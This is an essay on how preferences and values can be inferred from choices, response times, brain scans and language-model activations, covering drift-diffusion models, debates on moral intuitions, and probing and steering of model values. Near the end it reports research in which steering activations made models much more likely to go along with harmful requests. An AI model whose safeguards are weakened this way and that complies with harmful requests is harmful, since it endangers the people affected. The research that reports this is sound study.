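On this view, the brain contains a, b, c and d, but nothing in it computes f. Similarly, a car's stopping distance depends on its brakes, tyres and weight, but the car has no "stopping distance" component.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but replied that the label might still turn out to be a natural one once people had worked out what they meant by it. The comparison with cars partly supports him, because stopping distance is a useful and well-defined idea even though it isn't a component of the car. Another reader argued that if people find it useful to think about preferences, an AI probably would too, since the idea helps predict how someone will change plans when they learn something new. Armstrong was less sure, because people's intuitive understanding of other minds may make the idea seem simpler than it is. He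 thought researchers should investigate the question empirically.

If Byrnes is right, brain research could still measure everything that f depends on. But two people who agreed on all the measurements could disagree about f, and so about what the woman values.

### What response times add

Response times are easy to collect and give evidence about how someone decides. The softmax rule, fitted only to the woman's choices, can't separate how strong her preference is from how closely she follows it. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists often use for quick decisions, can separate similar quantities because it also uses response times.

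In this model, noisy evidence builds up from zero until it reaches a bound at +a, where she takes the apple, or at −a, where she takes the biscuit. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the apple. If the noise has a standard size of 1, then

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is about 0.46 when va is 0.5. Two quite different people could therefore make the same choices:

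| Drift | Bounds | Chooses the apple | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 1 | ±0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |

The first person has a weaker preference and waits for more evidence, while the second has a stronger preference and decides hastily. An experimenter could tell which was which by timing their choices and subtracting the time it takes to see the snacks and press a key.

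This is possible because we assume that the drift represents preference and the bounds represent caution. Suppose instead that the woman prefers biscuits, but evidence in favour of the biscuit pushes her towards the apple. This anti-greedy chooser would make the same choices, in the same times, as someone who prefers apples and chooses accordingly. Nobody would believe this about her, but her choices and response times don't rule it out.

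More plausibly, she has no preference but starts closer to the apple's bound, perhaps because she is used to taking apples. With no drift, bounds at ±1 and a starting point of 0.46, she would again choose the apple 73% of the time. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) shows that someone who starts halfway between the bounds takes equally long on average to choose either option. She would take an average of 0.62 seconds to choose the apple and 1.24 seconds to choose the biscuit. In this case, researchers could therefore tell from her response times that she leans towards apples even before considering the options. They would still have to decide whether this is a bias or one of her preferences.

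Economists have used response times to avoid a different assumption, about the noise in people's choices. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the known result that choice frequencies reveal no preference without such an assumption. Suppose that on the 73 occasions when the woman takes the apple, it is worth 1 more to her than the biscuit, but on the other 27 the biscuit is worth 4 more. The biscuit is then worth (27 × 4 − 73 × 1) / 100 = 0.35 more to her on average, although she usually takes the apple.

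Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when one option is worth much more to them at that moment. If so, the 27 biscuits would be her quickest choices. They prove that an observer can conclude that she prefers the apple, whatever the shape of the noise, if for every time t

p × F_apple(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_biscuit(t)

Here p is the proportion of trials in which she takes the apple, and F is the proportion of her choices of a given snack that take no longer than t. To pass the test, the number of apples must never fall below the number of biscuits as the experimenter counts her choices from fastest to slowest. In the example, the first 27 choices are all biscuits, so she fails the test and the observer can't draw the conclusion.

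If the noise is also symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between things a person has never compared. Suppose the woman is slow to choose a cake over an apple but quick to choose it over a biscuit. The apple must be closer to the cake in value, so she prefers the apple to the biscuit. The comparison has to use particular percentiles of her response times rather than the averages, and the right percentiles depend on how often she chooses the cake.

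These results require fewer assumptions than most economic models, but they still require speed to reflect value. The woman who had no drift and started closer to the apple would pass the test. An economist who used the test would conclude that she prefers apples, while a psychologist who applied the drift-diffusion model to the same choices and response times could conclude that she is indifferent.

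Labels for brain activity can depend on assumptions in the same way. Researchers have interpreted activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during healthy food choices as a sign of self-control. *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* uses a drift-diffusion model to argue for a different label. The model predicts that healthy choices will go with more activity when health and taste conflict, but with less when they agree. Calling this activity "self-control" suggests that a dieter really values health and has to overcome a temptation, while calling it "evidence accumulation" suggests only that she is weighing health against taste.

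Researchers who train AI systems on people's preferences have also begun to use response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines response times with people's choices to learn a reward function, using a method that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the result. In earlier work it describes, adding response times let a simpler type of system learn from substantially less data. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences, and *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times in surveys to compare how strongly different groups prefer something.

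Combining different people's answers requires a further assumption. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate the average drift across a group, which it treats as a utilitarian measure of what the group prefers. Suppose nine people slightly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.2 each, and one strongly prefers B, with a drift of −3. If everyone's bounds are at ±1, about 54% of the group's choices will favour A. But the average drift is (9 × 0.2 − 3) / 10 = −0.12, which favours B.

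This calculation sets everyone's noise to 1. If the tenth person's noise, drift and bounds were all a quarter as large, she would make the same choices in the same times. Her drift would then be −0.75 and the average would be about 0.1, which favours A. Response times can't show which figure is right, so setting everyone's noise to 1 is a decision about how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

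### Predicting choices from brain activity

Response times are only available when people are choosing. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) tested whether brain activity could predict choices that people had not yet made. In a scanner, participants looked at pictures of 100 snacks. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the snacks, but not that they would later choose between them. After the scan, 17 of the participants chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with no snack appearing in more than one pair. For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 48 of the choices, used it to predict the other two, and repeated this until they had predictions for all 50.

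The predictions were significantly better than guessing for just over half of these participants. For them, the predictions were right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model gave a choice a 10-percentage-point higher probability, people made that choice about 8 points more often. The 68.2% figure leaves out the people for whom the method failed, so the method would probably be less accurate for a new person. Predictions of a whole group's average valuations were more accurate, even though they included everyone.

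Other studies have had mixed results. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, helped predict which crowdfunding projects people would support, before they could indicate their choice. But in *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression*, what people said about faces predicted whom they would choose at a speed-dating event, while activity in their ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum as they looked at the faces did not.

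Smith and colleagues' predictions were less accurate when they used activity from only the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex instead of the whole brain. They point out that attention and arousal tend to accompany value, so activity related to them can improve the predictions. This activity helps forecast what someone will buy, but it doesn't help determine what she values.

Although the method can predict a person's choices between new snacks without observing them, it first needs her choices between other snacks to learn how her brain activity relates to what she picks. This step relies on the structural assumption, because the model treats whatever she picked as what she preferred. If she picked biscuits because she was tired, it will learn to predict what she picks when she is tired. Even a scanner that predicted every choice perfectly would provide only black-box knowledge.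 An observer could learn from it that the woman was about to take the biscuit, but that is equally true on the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent accounts.

### Is there a true preference to find?

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and ask whether an observer could find it. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) doubts that people whose choices are inconsistent have underlying true preferences.

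Sugden discusses an experiment in which people chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy but filling snack, such as a Mars bar, if they were hungry when they chose, though their hunger had no obvious bearing on what they would want in a week. Some economists would call this a mistake and try to work out what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Sugden says that these economists imagine each person as having an "inner rational agent", with psychological forces distorting its preferences.

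In his view, the psychological explanation of the choices doesn't need such an agent. A Mars bar provides more energy and an apple is healthier. Hungry people pay more attention to energy than people who have just eaten, so they are more likely to choose the Mars bar. Both choices come from the same process. To call either choice a mistake, an economist would need to know how much attention each feature deserves.

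Giving every feature equal attention doesn't solve the problem, because it is unclear how to count them. Suppose the Mars bar is ahead by 6 points on energy and the apple is ahead by 4 on its effects on the body. With these two features, the Mars bar wins by 2. But if the economist splits effects on the body into health and slimness, and the apple is ahead by 4 on each, the apple wins by 2. Defining the right amount of attention as whatever would reveal the person's true preferences would be circular.

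Sugden finds the same difficulty in a published economic model of shoppers. Suppose someone rates a French wine 9 out of 10 and an Austrian wine 6. In a shop, where they cost $20 and $10, he buys the Austrian wine. In a restaurant, where they cost $50 and $40, he orders the French one, although the price difference is still $10. In the model, his choice changes because his attention shifts. Price stands out in the shop, where one wine costs twice as much as the other, while quality stands out more in the restaurant. The model also includes a "rational" preference that attention distorts. But what stands out depends only on the prices and qualities, so the rational preference doesn't help explain why his choice changes.

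The argument also applies to models like drift-diffusion. Sugden considers a related model, decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between possible outcomes until the evidence for one option is strong enough. Jane is deciding whether to buy or rent a house. Suppose buying would leave her £10,000 better off than renting if prices rise, and £12,000 worse off if they fall. If she spends 60% of her time thinking about rising prices, the evidence favours buying, because 0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 12,000 = £1,200. If gloomy news reduces that share to 50%, the evidence favours renting by £1,000. Sugden sees no reason why the share of time she happens to spend thinking about each outcome should determine which choice is correct.

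One reply is that people's true preferences appear once they have enough experience with a choice, but Sugden says 25 years of experiments show only that some inconsistencies fade with some kinds of experience. A better reply is that some mistakes come from false beliefs rather than from attention. If the woman is allergic to nuts and takes the biscuit because she wrongly believes it contains none, she herself would call the choice a mistake.

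Her changing appetite is harder to deal with. Suppose she is choosing a snack that will arrive next week, and her drift towards the apple is 0.5 after lunch and −0.5 before it. A complete account of her brain would explain both figures and predict what she would choose at any hour, but it would not determine which snack to send her. The researchers could ask her which of the two choices should count, but her answer might depend on whether she had eaten.

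## Can facts about the mechanism support or discredit a value judgment?

Suppose the researchers agree that the woman who broke the vase values honesty, and know why. Her parents praised her for telling the truth, and the thought of deceiving a friend has made her uneasy ever since. This history explains why she thinks it would be wrong to let her friend blame the cat, but it doesn't show that she is right. Someone whose parents taught him to despise foreigners has judgments with the same kind of history. Facts about how people reach a judgment can still give them reason to trust it more or less, but only when combined with an assumption about what the judgment should depend on.

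### Explaining and justifying

Someone who asks "Where does morality come from?" may want a scientific explanation of moral behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, a moral philosopher who asks it is more likely to want to know what justifies moral principles or what obligation is.

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that there is a logical gap between the two. As The New York Sun's *Putting Practice Into Ethics* puts it, premises that only describe what is the case can't yield an "ought". For example, the friend wrongly thinks the cat broke the vase, and the woman could correct her. Nothing follows from this about what the woman ought to do. If we add that people ought to correct their friends' false beliefs when they can, it follows that she ought to own up. (Logicians can construct trivial exceptions. "The cat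 is innocent" entails "the cat is innocent or everyone ought to lie", but this is no use to anyone deciding what to do.)

Facts are still relevant to moral questions despite Hume's point. Greene gives the example of juries in death penalty cases in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he circulated as work in progress. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects these juries' decisions. Together with the premise that race ought to make no difference, this implies that some of the decisions are unfair. No experiment supports the premise, but someone who accepts it and had assumed that juries were fair must change her mind about their fairness because of the research.

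Because of this gap, people also can't defend a judgment just by describing its origin. After *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Darwin joked in a letter that a newspaper had credited him with proving that might is right. Singer (2005) tells this story in *Ethics and Intuitions*. He thinks evolution explains why people feel stronger duties to their children than to strangers, but he denies that this explanation justifies the difference.

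### The argument against some moral intuitions

Philosophers often reject a moral theory because it conflicts with an intuition, a judgment that seems right without any argument. For example, utilitarianism seems to require pushing the stranger off the footbridge, and many people count this against it. Singer thinks the intuition deserves less respect. For most of human evolution, people lived in small groups and could only kill at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They therefore developed a strong emotional response to this kind of violence, but not to killing someone by flipping a switch. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

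Greene made a similar argument in *The Secret Joke of Kant’s Soul* (2008), using the imaging evidence for two processes. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs their shared argument roughly like this:

1. The emotional process behind characteristically deontological intuitions, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push the stranger, responds to how personal a harm is.
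2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So this process responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So these intuitions, unlike characteristically utilitarian ones, have no force as evidence about what is right.

Greene considers this a fair version of the argument, except that he would conclude only that the intuitions are less reliable. The argument is consistent with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" because it includes a moral premise, that it makes no moral difference whether a harm is personal. Singer and Greene both acknowledge that this premise is a moral one.

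Berker distinguishes this argument from some worse ones. One is that the intuitions must be wrong because emotions produce them. But many philosophers think emotions help people recognise what matters, and Singer himself describes two patients with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who lied, stole and acted violently without remorse. Another bad argument is that emotional responses are quick rules of thumb, which often go wrong. Psychologists can count the errors such rules cause in probability problems because they know the right answers, but the right answers to moral dilemmas are in dispute.

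### What work do the brain scans do?

Berker doubts that deontological intuitions respond to how personal a harm is. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, although doing so meets every condition in Greene's 2001 definition of a personal harm. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas from the 2001 study. Most of them saw a choice between a deontological and a utilitarian option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. The study's personal and impersonal dilemmas therefore corresponded poorly to deontological and utilitarian judgments.

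Even if personal harm did explain the intuitions, utilitarian judgments might be no better. A deontologist could say that the process behind utilitarian judgments leaves out something important, such as the difference between accepting a burden for one's own later benefit and imposing it on someone else. The two sides already disagreed about whether that difference matters.

Berker's main objection is that the neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument. The argument would be just as convincing without the word "emotional", or if a single process produced both kinds of judgment. It depends on which features of a case people's judgments respond to, and on whether those features matter morally. We can find out which features people respond to by changing the cases and asking for their judgments, but we need a moral premise to establish whether those features matter.

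To test his objection, Berker imagines that a brain region active during a blatant logical error is also active when people judge that killing babies is wrong. Nobody would abandon the judgment because of this. It would be more sensible to doubt the reverse inference from shared brain activity to a shared error. If the moral judgment did rest on the same confusion as the logical error, people should give it up, but they could confirm the confusion by examining the reasoning. Berker accepts that the scan might have helped them decide where to look. He compares it to a friend's suggestion to try a certain theorem in a proof, which may be invaluable even though the finished proof doesn't rely on the friend's word.

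### Pushing and opening a trapdoor

In his reply, Greene agrees that the argument doesn't need neuroscience. He says his theory is psychological and brain scans are only one source of support for it. But he maintains that science does contribute to the argument, and cites an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2009. Separate groups read versions of the footbridge case that differed in how the stranger ended up on the track.

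| What you would do to the stranger | People who approved |
|---|---|
| Push him with your hands | 31% |
| Push him with a pole | 33% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor, using a switch next to him | 59% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor, using a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Neither touching the stranger nor the distance to the switch made a significant difference. The important factor seems to be whether the force comes from your own muscles, which Greene calls "personal force". He adds the moral premise that personal force doesn't affect whether the act is acceptable, and concludes that people's judgments of these cases are somewhat unreliable.

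Berker suggested that people might disapprove of pushing because they doubted it would work. The researchers had asked participants what they expected to happen in real life, and adjusting for the answers reduced the gap between the footbridge case and the ordinary switch case by only about 10%.

The experiment is good evidence that personal force affects people's judgments. If it shouldn't affect them, people should give the same answer about pushing and the trapdoor, but they could do that by condemning both. About four in ten people rejected the trapdoor anyway, and personal force can't explain their judgment because nobody pushes anyone. Greene and his colleagues found that judgments also depended on whether the victim's death was a means of saving the others or a side effect, a distinction many philosophers think matters morally. Because the experiment used questionnaires, not brain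 scans, it supports Greene's claim that psychology can matter to ethics without weakening Berker's claim about neuroscience.

### Unfamiliar problems

In 2014 Greene offered a different argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well in conditions their designers anticipated. Automatic moral responses likewise depend on information from genes, culture and personal experience. *Cognitive Miracles* quotes his conclusion that "it would be a cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good moral instincts about unfamiliar problems. Greene therefore recommends relying more on conscious reasoning for such problems.

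This restores some role for evidence about the mechanism. Someone making the argument has to show that an automatic process produced a judgment and that nothing in that process's history prepared it for the problem, but doesn't have to decide in advance whether pushing is morally different from hitting a switch. Brain scans could contribute evidence, but so could experiments that put people under time pressure.

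It is hard to know which problems are unfamiliar, and Dale (2020) critically examines this notion of unfamiliarity in *Neurons and normativity*. *Cognitive Miracles* objects that if we know little about how fast processes work in ethics, we can't tell which problems are unfamiliar to them. Someone can catch a ball of a size and colour she has never seen, because it falls like any other ball. The footbridge case is also new in some ways and familiar in others. Few people have had to stop a trolley, but on Singer's account, pushing a man to his death is the sort of act that human emotions evolved to deal with. Greene could answer that pushing someone has hardly ever been a way of saving five lives. But every case is new in some respect, and to decide whether the old response is unreliable in this one, we need some idea of what that response ought to take into account.

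The argument also favours utilitarian judgments only if they come from conscious reasoning more often than deontological ones do. Singer cited reaction times as evidence that they do, but reanalysis did not support this, and Bago and De Neys's experiments suggest that most utilitarian answers come quickly. Even slow reasoning starts from beliefs, such as the belief that every life counts equally. People got that belief from genes, culture and experience too, or from reasoning that began with other beliefs of this kind. Königs (2018) thinks it is unclear whether Greene's argument for utilitarianism needs the neuroscience.

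### Arguments from evolution

Singer believes that evolution produced the aversion to pushing but not the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he considers rational. Berker finds this hard to believe, since the ability to make utilitarian judgments must also have evolved. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed more careful arguments from evolution, which apply to far more than trolley cases.

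These arguments are easiest to understand by comparison with arithmetic. Suppose an early human saw two lions enter a cave and one come out. She was more likely to survive if she believed that one lion was still inside, and this belief helped her because it was true. Now suppose she believed she ought to look after her children. Parents with this belief left more descendants, which explains why it became common, but the explanation works equally well whether or not the belief is true. If evolution would have given people the same moral beliefs even if those beliefs were false, having them is no evidence that they are true.

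Joyce concludes that all moral judgments are unjustified. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that evolution casts doubt on value judgments only if we assume realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone values. If evolution had nothing to do with these independent facts, it would be an enormous coincidence for people's values to match them. A realist could reply that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognised the facts. Street thinks a simpler explanation is scientifically better, namely that certain attitudes led people to behave in ways that left more offspring. She treats the dilemma as a reason to reject realism rather than to stop valuing things.

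In 2011 Kahane argued that arguments of this type tend to discredit too much. They claim that evolution explains a judgment and that evolution doesn't track moral truth. If this is enough to discredit the judgment that it is wrong to push the stranger, it is hard to see why it doesn't also discredit the judgment that pain is bad, which utilitarians need. Anyone who wants to discredit only deontological intuitions must show that evolution tracked the truth about pain but not about pushing. Brain scans can't show this because they can't measure moral truth.

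Evolutionary explanations are more useful against narrower targets. Greene discusses a half-brother and half-sister who met as adults and fell in love, and supposes that both have been sterilised. If people's aversion to incest evolved because inbreeding causes genetic disease, he sees no reason to give it any moral weight in this case, since the couple can't have children. His argument relies on the judgment that disease is bad. Greene acknowledges that there could be another reason to object to the relationship. An argument like this can remove one reason for believing something, but it can't show that the belief is false.

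### Intuitions that come from learning

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that intuitions often deserve more trust than these arguments suggest. In his view, many intuitions come from a flexible learning system that combines a lot of experience, much of which people can't put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she noticed. Her feeling is a good reason to call a doctor, even though it is automatic and emotional.

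Railton's approach suggests another interpretation of an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong. When they realised that their reasons didn't fit the story, many still said it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Singer takes this as evidence that the intuition produced the judgment and the reasons came later. Railton compares the siblings to a pair who play Russian roulette and come to no harm. Their luck doesn't make the game acceptable, and someone who condemned it would be responding to a real risk. People who condemn the siblings may likewise be responding to what could have happened to the relationship, even if they can't say so.

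Greene (2017) argues, however, that a learning system produces good intuitions only if its experience is representative and its feedback rewards the right things. He accepts that intuitions give reasonably good advice about everyday cooperation within a group. But groups that disagree about morality also disagree about which feedback is right, so he thinks their intuitions can't settle the dispute. Freiman, in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, thinks Greene should go further in defending everyday intuitions. Freiman argues that these intuitions can make cooperation work only if people don't think like utilitarians at all in some parts of life.

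The woman's unease about lying could have come from good training, such as seeing lies damage many friendships, or from bad training, such as having parents who punished only the lies they discovered. Researchers could describe lies to her that vary separately in how much they would hurt a friend and how likely the friend is to find out. Suppose her unease rises by 3 points on a ten-point scale when the harm goes from small to large, but does not change when discovery becomes more likely. This would support her judgment about the vase, if harm to friends is part of what makes lying wrong. If her unease depended only on the risk of discovery, she would have reason to trust it less.

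### A judgment that depends on order

Suppose 200 people judge both the switch case and the footbridge case. A randomly chosen 100 read the switch case first, and 85 of them approve of hitting the switch. The other 100 read the footbridge case first, and only 60 of them approve of hitting the switch. These numbers are invented, but experiments have found effects in the same direction. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

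If the two groups are otherwise alike, at least 25 in every 100 people would have answered differently in the other order. The order doesn't change what happens to anyone on the tracks, so each of these people would be wrong in one of the two orders, whichever answer is right. Someone who judged the switch case just after reading another dilemma therefore has a reason to be less confident in that judgment and to think about the case again on its own.

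The finding doesn't show whether it is right or wrong to hit the switch. It also casts more doubt on some people's judgments than on others'. At least 45 people in every 100 would approve in either order, because 85 + 60 − 100 = 45. An effect of order isn't always a mistake, either. Thinking about the footbridge may remind people that the person on the side track would otherwise live. To test this, the researchers could let everyone reconsider after reading both cases. If the two groups then agreed, the footbridge case might have given people something relevant to think about. If they remained 25 points apart, their answers would still depend on which case they happened to read first.

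Now suppose the participants were also in a brain scanner, and amygdala activity stayed high during the switch case in those who had read the footbridge case first. Suppose too that, within this group, the people with the most activity were the least likely to approve. This might explain how the order affected them, but it wouldn't give them any further reason to doubt their answers. The same 25-point difference would justify the same doubt if the researchers had never used a scanner, or had found the activity in a region associated with memory instead. If the activity had stayed high but 85 people in each group had approved, the order would give them no reason to doubt their answers.

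The scans could still suggest a remedy, such as waiting until the emotion has faded, though the researchers would have to check that this removed the difference. They could also help when a behavioural test is impossible. A judge who sentenced a thief yesterday, straight after hearing a murder case, can't now hear the cases in the other order. A recording of her brain activity might indicate that the murder case was still affecting her, but only because earlier experiments had linked that kind of activity to changes in the sentences people give. It would give her a reason to reconsider only if the murder case should not have affected the thief's sentence.

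## Do the methods work on systems whose insides are fully known?

A recording of a person's brain as they make a value judgment would help only if researchers had correctly worked out what that kind of activity does. They can rarely check this, because nobody has an independent account of how a brain reaches a judgment. But they can try the same methods on a machine whose workings are known because people designed it. If the methods can't reveal how the machine works, similar results from brains deserve less trust.

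### A microprocessor as a test subject

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors (tiny switches) at every moment. They treated the opening seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

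Engineers already know how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

In their lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 stopped only one game each, and the rest stopped two. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though a researcher who got this result from a brain might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor that stops only that game might belong to an adder that Donkey Kong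 uses while starting up and the other two games don't.

Jonas and Kording also treated each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much as some orbitofrontal cells are tuned to the value of a juice, but none of the five they illustrated has a direct role in setting the brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Suppose a transistor is used only for arithmetic, and a bright title screen happens to need more arithmetic than a dark level. If the transistor switches 40 times per interval while the chip draws the title screen and 10 times while it loads the level, its firing rate will rise with brightness.

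Other methods did slightly better. Granger causality, for example, tests whether past activity in one area improves predictions of activity in another. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, affect its accumulator, where results build up. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but someone who discovered those signals still wouldn't know what the chip was computing.

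Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain. Neurons are noisier than transistors, have far more inputs, and evolved rather than being designed. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it has only one type of transistor, it does the same thing every time, and they can run any experiment they like in the simulation.

Jonas and Kording's reply is more convincing for tuning curves than for lesions. Brains have spare capacity, so neuroscientists usually study damage to whole regions, and Jonas and Kording concede that removing an entire graphics chip might roughly separate some functions. They also say that their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The best experiments on value are closer to that condition. Ballesta and colleagues used the ranges of amounts in which two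 juices were offered to predict which way an electrical current would shift a monkey's choices, a kind of test that tuning curves alone don't provide.

### Reading values from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text passes through a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model can read and change any of these numbers. Unlike with the chip, they have no complete explanation of the model to check their results against, but they can test any explanation by changing the activations it involves.

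A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from the activations. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, used probes to look for the ten values in Schwartz's model. For security, they proceeded roughly like this:

1. They had another model, GPT-4o, write pairs of short texts. In one, a school principal starts an anti-bullying programme so that students feel safe. In its partner, she decides against the programme.
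2. They ran the texts through the model they were studying and recorded the activations, e, at each layer.
3. They fitted a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that P came out close to 1 for texts that favour security and close to 0 for texts that oppose it:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

Here w·e means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Real layers have thousands of activations, but if a layer had only two, 0.2 and 0.1, with weights of 3 and 4 and b = −2, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 = −1, and P would be about 0.27.

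The pairs matter because without them a probe could tell the texts for and against a value apart by their topics, just as a brain signal for sweetness could be mistaken for a signal of value. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples for and against security without pairing them, the two sets of texts were about different things. Of the 25 most frequent words in the texts favouring security, 22 were missing from the other set's top 25, including "digital", "online" and "financial". Matching the texts reduced the number of unshared words to 8, mostly words like "safe" and "secure".

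A probe may detect the right property from an activation the model doesn't use. Suppose two activations both equal 1 exactly when the model is about to advise someone to be honest, but only the first affects later layers. A probe that reads the second will predict the advice perfectly, but changing that activation won't change the advice.

### Changing the activations

Steering tests whether the signal can affect what the model writes. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model is running. Jin and colleagues got theirs by dividing the probe's weights by their overall length:

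v = w / ‖w‖

new e = e + εv

In the example with two activations, the length of w is 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). To raise P from 0.27 to 0.9, the sum must rise from −1 to about 2.2, so ε is 3.2 / 5 = 0.64. The activations become about 0.58 and 0.61, and the model continues its computation with these values.

Steering worked well on Llama-2-7b-chat. According to three human judges, the steered model's answers put the intended value first 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when Jin and colleagues just told the model to play someone with that value. Adding the steering vector therefore has a causal effect on the answers. To find out whether the model normally depends on this signal, researchers would also have to remove it and see whether the model stopped favouring security in cases where it usually does.

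The steering also lowered the model's score on multiple-choice exam questions unrelated to the ten values, from 47.6% to 27.2%, when guessing would get about 25%. Jin and colleagues added a gate, a separate program that turns the steering off unless a question involves the value, and the score recovered to 45.5%. But the gate doesn't make the steering itself more precise. If someone asked whether to admit to breaking a vase, the gate would leave the steering on, and any harm it does to the model's reasoning would remain.

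Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a model uses the same mechanism when it expresses a value unprompted as when someone tells it to. They gave models 26,334 questions from real users, sometimes adding an instruction to hold a particular value. For each value, they averaged the activations in answers that expressed it and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. This produced an "intrinsic" vector from the answers without instructions and a "prompted" vector from the answers with them.

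The two vectors partly overlapped. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that pointed in the other's direction, and steered with what was left. The table gives the change in how strongly one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, endorsed the intended value on a six-point questionnaire, averaged across ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Whole vector | After removing the overlap |
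|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.47 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.62 |

The prompted vector evidently contained something else that affected the answers. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, so a large part of it wasn't specific to any one value. When Han and colleagues steered models in this shared direction, the models became more obedient in general. They followed instructions about grammatical gender in translations more often and were much more likely to go along with harmful requests.

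A researcher who built a "benevolence vector" from prompted answers could therefore make a model talk more about kindness and also make it easier to misuse. Han and colleagues limited the strength of their value steering so that scores on a general exam fell by less than 5 points, but that kind of exam doesn't measure obedience.

### Neurons for value and surprise

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, went further and claimed that language models contain counterparts of the brain's value and dopamine neurons. By "value" they mean how likely the model is to solve a problem correctly. They trained a probe, a small neural network, using the same kind of prediction error that researchers use to describe dopamine. The probe could estimate from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, and it did about as well using less than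 1% of a layer's activations, which they call value neurons.

They then did the equivalent of a lesion study on a model that solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. When they set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero, accuracy fell to 20.3%, averaged across four layers, if they chose the value neurons, but only to 74.6% if they chose neurons at random.

The model clearly needs these neurons for maths, but perhaps not because they estimate its chance of success. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game on the chip, though none of those transistors encoded an estimate. If a few neurons carry information that most later layers use, a probe may rely on them, and removing them will ruin performance on almost any task. Removing randomly chosen neurons is therefore a weak control. A better control would be to remove equally active neurons that the probe doesn't use. Researchers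 could also raise or lower the supposed estimate slightly and see whether the model checks its work less or more often while its arithmetic stays the same.

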